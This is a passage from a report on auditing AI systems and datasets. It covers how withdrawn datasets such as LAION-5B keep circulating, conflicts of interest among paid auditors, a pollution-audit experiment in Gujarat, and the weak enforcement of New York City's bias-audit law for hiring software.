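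*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier count by the same team, found 135 papers that had used DukeMTMC's data since its removal. At least 116 of them used it through derived datasets, so most researchers no longer needed the original. Many of the papers had appeared at the field's leading conferences, so reviewers had accepted the use of the data too.

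The makers also did not clearly tell people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft said that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gives a researcher no reason to avoid it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not on the dataset's page, which stopped working. The official copies of both licences disappeared with the data, including Microsoft's, which prohibited redistribution. Someone who found a copy of either dataset elsewhere could easily have missed the withdrawal and any licence restrictions.

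Peng and colleagues did not count papers that used Tiny Images. MIT's request to delete all copies was much clearer than Microsoft's explanation, so researchers may have been more likely to comply. Parts of Tiny Images survive in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard research datasets. CIFAR-10 has its own labels, which do not include the offensive categories.

Old copies can also help auditors. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, audited LAION-400M using a copy made before LAION took its datasets offline.

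### LAION-5B comes back without the illegal links

LAION-5B is a larger successor to LAION-400M, with about 5.8 billion links to images and their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December. It released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

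LAION found the links using hashes, short codes calculated from files that can be used to identify them. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. LAION had already calculated hashes for its own images in 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare the two lists without opening any pictures. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the others had probably stopped working by then. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

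The corrected dataset comes in two versions. One excludes about 65 million entries that an image classifier rated as very likely to be unsafe and whose text also looked suspicious. The other excludes about 176 million, which removes most of the sexual content. Owners of an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete any entries that aren't on it. The comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because millions of harmless ones were removed with them. The re-release's best feature is this easy way to repair existing copies, but owners still have to choose to use it.

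The fault was illegal content, not bias, and LAION's announcement doesn't mention a similar fix for the hateful captions that auditors had reported in 2023. Some of those captions may have disappeared with the sexual content, but an image classifier misses hateful captions on inoffensive pictures. Filtering can also remove images of some groups more than others, so the new version needs its own audit.

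LAION was right to deal with child abuse images first, because they are far worse than hateful captions and are a crime to possess. They are also easier to remove, since experts have already listed many of them and nobody argues that a research dataset should keep any. No such list exists for hateful captions, and a stereotyped association may come from thousands of captions that are each unobjectionable. To correct such an association, LAION would have to decide, for example, how often men and women should appear as nurses, and then drop or add pictures to match. LAION could more easily publish a hatefulness score for every caption, as it already does for unsafe images, and let users choose a cut-off.

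### Models keep what they learned

Deleting a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs fit the examples better. Afterward, the model uses those weights and doesn't look anything up in the dataset. Some of the examples may even be recoverable from the model. Prabhu and Birhane note that researchers have extracted faces from face-recognition models.

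To benefit from a repaired dataset, a developer has to train the model again. Starting from scratch is the most reliable method, but it can be very expensive. Further training on better data is cheaper, and the experiments in *CLIP the Bias* suggest that it may be enough for some biases. It would not guarantee that a particular person's face or an offensive label had been removed from the model.

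Models trained on a dataset also spread further than the dataset itself, often without its restrictions. Microsoft had allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories offering models trained on it, and only 3 passed on that condition. A company that downloads such a model may not know what it was trained on. To find out whether repairing a dataset has helped anyone, an auditor has to test the models in use.

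### Does withdrawal punish openness?

Crawford and Paglen were among ImageNet's harshest critics, but in *Excavating AI* (2019) they argue against simply making datasets disappear. Withdrawing a dataset does little to stop the harm, because people have already downloaded the data and built systems with it. It also makes the harm harder to investigate, because researchers can't trace a bias in one of those systems back to its source once the public copy is gone.

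Withdrawals may also give companies a reason to keep their data secret. Anyone could look up the slurs in Tiny Images because MIT had published it, but Prabhu and Birhane point out that outsiders could not inspect Google's JFT-300M, which had more than 300 million images. Companies have commercial and legal reasons for secrecy too, so it is hard to prove that withdrawals have made them more secretive.

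These arguments are strong when the fault lies in the labels, because a researcher can delete a slur from a list of categories, publish a record of the change and leave the rest of the dataset available. They are much weaker when the fault lies in the pictures. People filmed on a campus without their consent have a stronger claim than researchers who want to study the footage, and no research interest justifies distributing images of child abuse. It would also be odd to keep a harmful dataset public merely because other companies hide theirs. It would be better to require those companies to give auditors access.

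After withdrawing a dataset, its makers could still let vetted researchers examine it under supervision, except where the law forbids keeping it. They could also leave a permanent page with a description of what was wrong, the licence and a list of known derived datasets. Peng and colleagues also want conferences to ask authors whether the datasets they used have been withdrawn. This would take very little effort and would reach researchers who never visit the original website.

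Auditors can help by warning a dataset's makers before publishing. LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION has an interest in shifting some of the blame, but its complaint is reasonable, because the links remained available in the meantime. Private notice with a short deadline would have let LAION take the dataset down sooner without letting it suppress the findings.

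## Do paid and legally required audits work better?

A company that commissions an audit can give the auditor access that uninvited outsiders lack, and a law can make companies commission one. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who have a reason to please them. An experiment in India made pollution auditors much more honest by changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. New York City's law on hiring software includes none of these changes, and few employers have published audits under it.

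### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and a company can look for an auditor known to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of this from other industries. Car owners were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell owners other services were more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

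The evidence is mixed on whether changing auditors regularly helps. A new auditor has no relationship with the client to protect, but knows less about the business. On a large platform, a new auditor might take months just to understand the advertising data.

Audits of two hiring-software companies show how much a client can control. Pymetrics helped to decide which questions its auditors would ask. HireVue's auditor reviewed the documents for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Neither case shows that an auditor lied, but a company can get a favourable report from an honest auditor by limiting what the auditor examines.

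### What auditors report about their own work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people in or around the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their methods, only seven provided any documentation, and four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more, yet 82% of respondents supported a legal duty to disclose at least the main results.

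Only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. Auditors disagreed about whether a law should define what an audit involves. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that without a definition, dishonest firms would rush to sell worthless audits. Cathy O'Neil, who led ORCAA, the firm that audited HireVue, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

Auditors also had little power over whether clients acted on their findings. About two-thirds (28 of 43) said clients would not commit to fixing problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that a client did not make. A single rejected recommendation in a whole career would be enough to count toward the 80%, so that figure sounds worse than it is. Still, it suggests that paying for an audit does not commit a company to acting on it.

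A contract did not guarantee access either. Among hired auditors, 58% lacked some of the data or technical access they needed, compared with 50% of independent auditors and none of those who worked inside the company. The survey included only 16 hired and 11 independent auditors, too few for the difference between 58% and 50% to be meaningful. Most respondents were American. The survey also predates New York's law, so auditors may work differently now.

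### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to the new system for two years.

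| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

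The ordinary fee was suspiciously low. Most of the factories made textiles, and properly measuring a textile factory's pollution cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat measurements at factories in both groups. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. False reports of compliance made up 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by 81%, to about 5%. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the ordinary system reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit, when 59% did.

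Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the ordinary one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

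Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for a small breach, but took such action more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

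The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the factories received them as a package. The bonus probably helped, since auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if a central fund paid auditors but factories still chose them, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency.

The new system did not lead more factories to submit an audit. In both years, 70% of factories under the new system submitted one, compared with 74% of the others in the first year and 64% in the second. Better incentives for auditors can't help if a company avoids the audit.

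### Which of these changes would suit AI?

A regulator could easily copy the first two changes. It could charge a fee to every company that uses a certain kind of software and use the money to pay auditors it assigns from an approved list. Raji and colleagues recommend a central fund or an outside body that chooses the auditor. They also propose an oversight board like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also sold it consulting services. Such a board could ban AI auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

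Repeating an audit is harder for AI than for pollution, where an inspector can take a second sample from the same chimney. A second bias auditor who gets the same records from the company will miss whatever those records omit. To make a useful check, the second auditor would need raw records selected by the regulator, or direct access to the software, which would let them submit test applications and compare the answers with those in the first audit. Testing the software this way would be cheap compared with sending a team to a factory.

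A bonus for accuracy also requires agreement on the right answer. Gujarat had legal limits and standard ways of measuring each pollutant, whereas two competent bias auditors can choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions. The regulator would first have to specify which measure, groups and data to use. Auditors would still need training. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. Raji and colleagues also warn that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

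The penalties may be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy, because most laws on AI bias don't set a limit that a company can break. Without penalties, honest reports might not have made Gujarat's factories any cleaner.

### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies in the city can use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or in the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

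Breaking the law can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law doesn't define "violation", which could mean one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The calculation depends on what the software does. If it accepts or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates.

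If the software gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 20, who are 15 men and 5 women, the women's chance of an interview is a third of the men's.

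### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Software counts as an automated employment decision tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- The employer relies only on the tool's score, ranking or other simple output.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other factor.
- The employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

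Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit.

Many employers have decided that New York City's law on AI in hiring doesn't apply to them. They usually argue that their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions, according to Ben Fichter, whose company has audited dozens of software vendors, in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). That argument is wrong if the tool's output outweighs every other factor, but nobody outside the employer can easily check whether it does.

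### Few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

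Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses it, or might not know about the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have withheld an audit for fear of the consequences. It might also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or sent its notice by email or post, which the law allows. Only some of these are violations, and researchers can't tell from a missing web page which reason applies.

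The authors call this "null compliance". Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 of them, but 6% if it covered 300. When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers, 26 replied and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City to comply, an effect of the law that a count of audits would miss.

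The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But the law relies on job seekers finding this information. Trained students who spent half an hour looking often failed to find it, so ordinary applicants will probably do worse.

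### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the usual warning threshold. The earlier study found only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits with at least one low ratio. An audit that reports 20 ratios needs only one low ratio to be among the 53%. The later study also covers many more audits.

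Missing data makes the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and sometimes they outnumbered those who had. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants, the most-selected group, and 45 of the 100 applicants who said they were Black, so the ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 45 of 150 Black applicants, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

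Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is probably a better guide to how often missing data could change an audit's results.

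Some audits are even weaker evidence of what happens to real applicants. The law lets employers use an audit that combines data from several companies, so an employer may publish results that include little or none of its own data. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use "test data", as they did in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores will probably find little difference between groups, however biased the software is.

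The auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. An impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate. O'Neil's worry that a law might define audits too narrowly and O'Sullivan's worry about poor audits both seem justified, because auditors did bad work even under a narrow definition.

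### Why a low ratio need not lead to a repair

An employer can comply with the law by publishing an impact ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the software. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to fix the software, tell the vendor or review past rejections. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to invoke them. Applicants can choose not to apply, but that is little help to someone who needs a job, and the law doesn't require employers to offer a human review instead.

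The employer may also be unable to fix the model, because most employers lease their software from a vendor that trains and controls it. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has much less power over software companies elsewhere. An employer can ask the vendor for changes or switch to another, and a large customer will have more influence than a small one.

Publishing a low ratio can be riskier than publishing nothing, because it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more than the city's fine. In *Auditing Work*, by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 16 experts and practitioners described how the law worked in practice, and several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped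 using the software. Published audits are therefore likely to look better than unpublished ones. Yet more than half of the published audits in the later study included a low ratio, so fear of lawsuits doesn't stop every employer from publishing one.

When the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States finds certain defects in an audit firm's work, it keeps them private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. As one compromise, New York could similarly let employers report a low ratio to the city in confidence, and publish it only if they had not fixed the problem within a year. This would give employers a reason to repair the software instead of hiding the audit, but people rejected in the meantime might never find out about the low ratio.

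No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same employers over time, but only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that such laws require employers to send every audit to a public archive, which would cost little and make it obvious when an employer stopped publishing.

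### Weak enforcement and a tougher agency

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But people rarely complain about software they don't know an employer has used. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one. The Comptroller's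 staff could identify only potential violations because they also had difficulty deciding which tools the law covers, but such a large difference suggests that the department had not searched thoroughly.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They predict stricter enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under this law and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

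The department seemed to be getting tougher in general in 2026. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, is the former federal official who rejected Facebook's excuse for shutting out the New York University researchers. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes more aggressive enforcement and more money and staff. It covers the department's work as a whole, so it is weak evidence about audits of hiring software. More staff could help the department check employers' claims that the audit law doesn't cover them, but only if it investigates without waiting for a complaint. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

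### What other laws require

Most other laws give companies even more control over the testing. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats hiring software as "high-risk", so its providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. This goes further than New York's law, which only requires measuring bias. But these providers can usually certify their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

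The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms. However, Raji and colleagues point out that the Commission's proposal for the law let each platform choose and pay its auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use it, but doesn't require an audit. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, don't require one either, but they let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good the testing was and how the employer responded to the results. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination every year, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

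California's approach has an advantage over New York's, because an employer that tests carefully and fixes the problems it finds can cite this in its defence. In New York, the same employer might mainly be creating evidence against itself. But California's approach gives employers little reason to test if they don't expect to be sued.

Neither these employment laws nor the AI Act gives independent researchers a right to test the software. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that Europe needs audits by researchers and civil society as well as the AI Act's checks. Otherwise, professional firms will probably shape the field. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a market driven largely by traditional auditors, standards bodies and investors. New York's law helps researchers a little, because they can read whatever employers publish. They would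 learn far more if the city let them check a random sample of the audits against the original records, as the engineering colleges checked the pollution readings in Gujarat.
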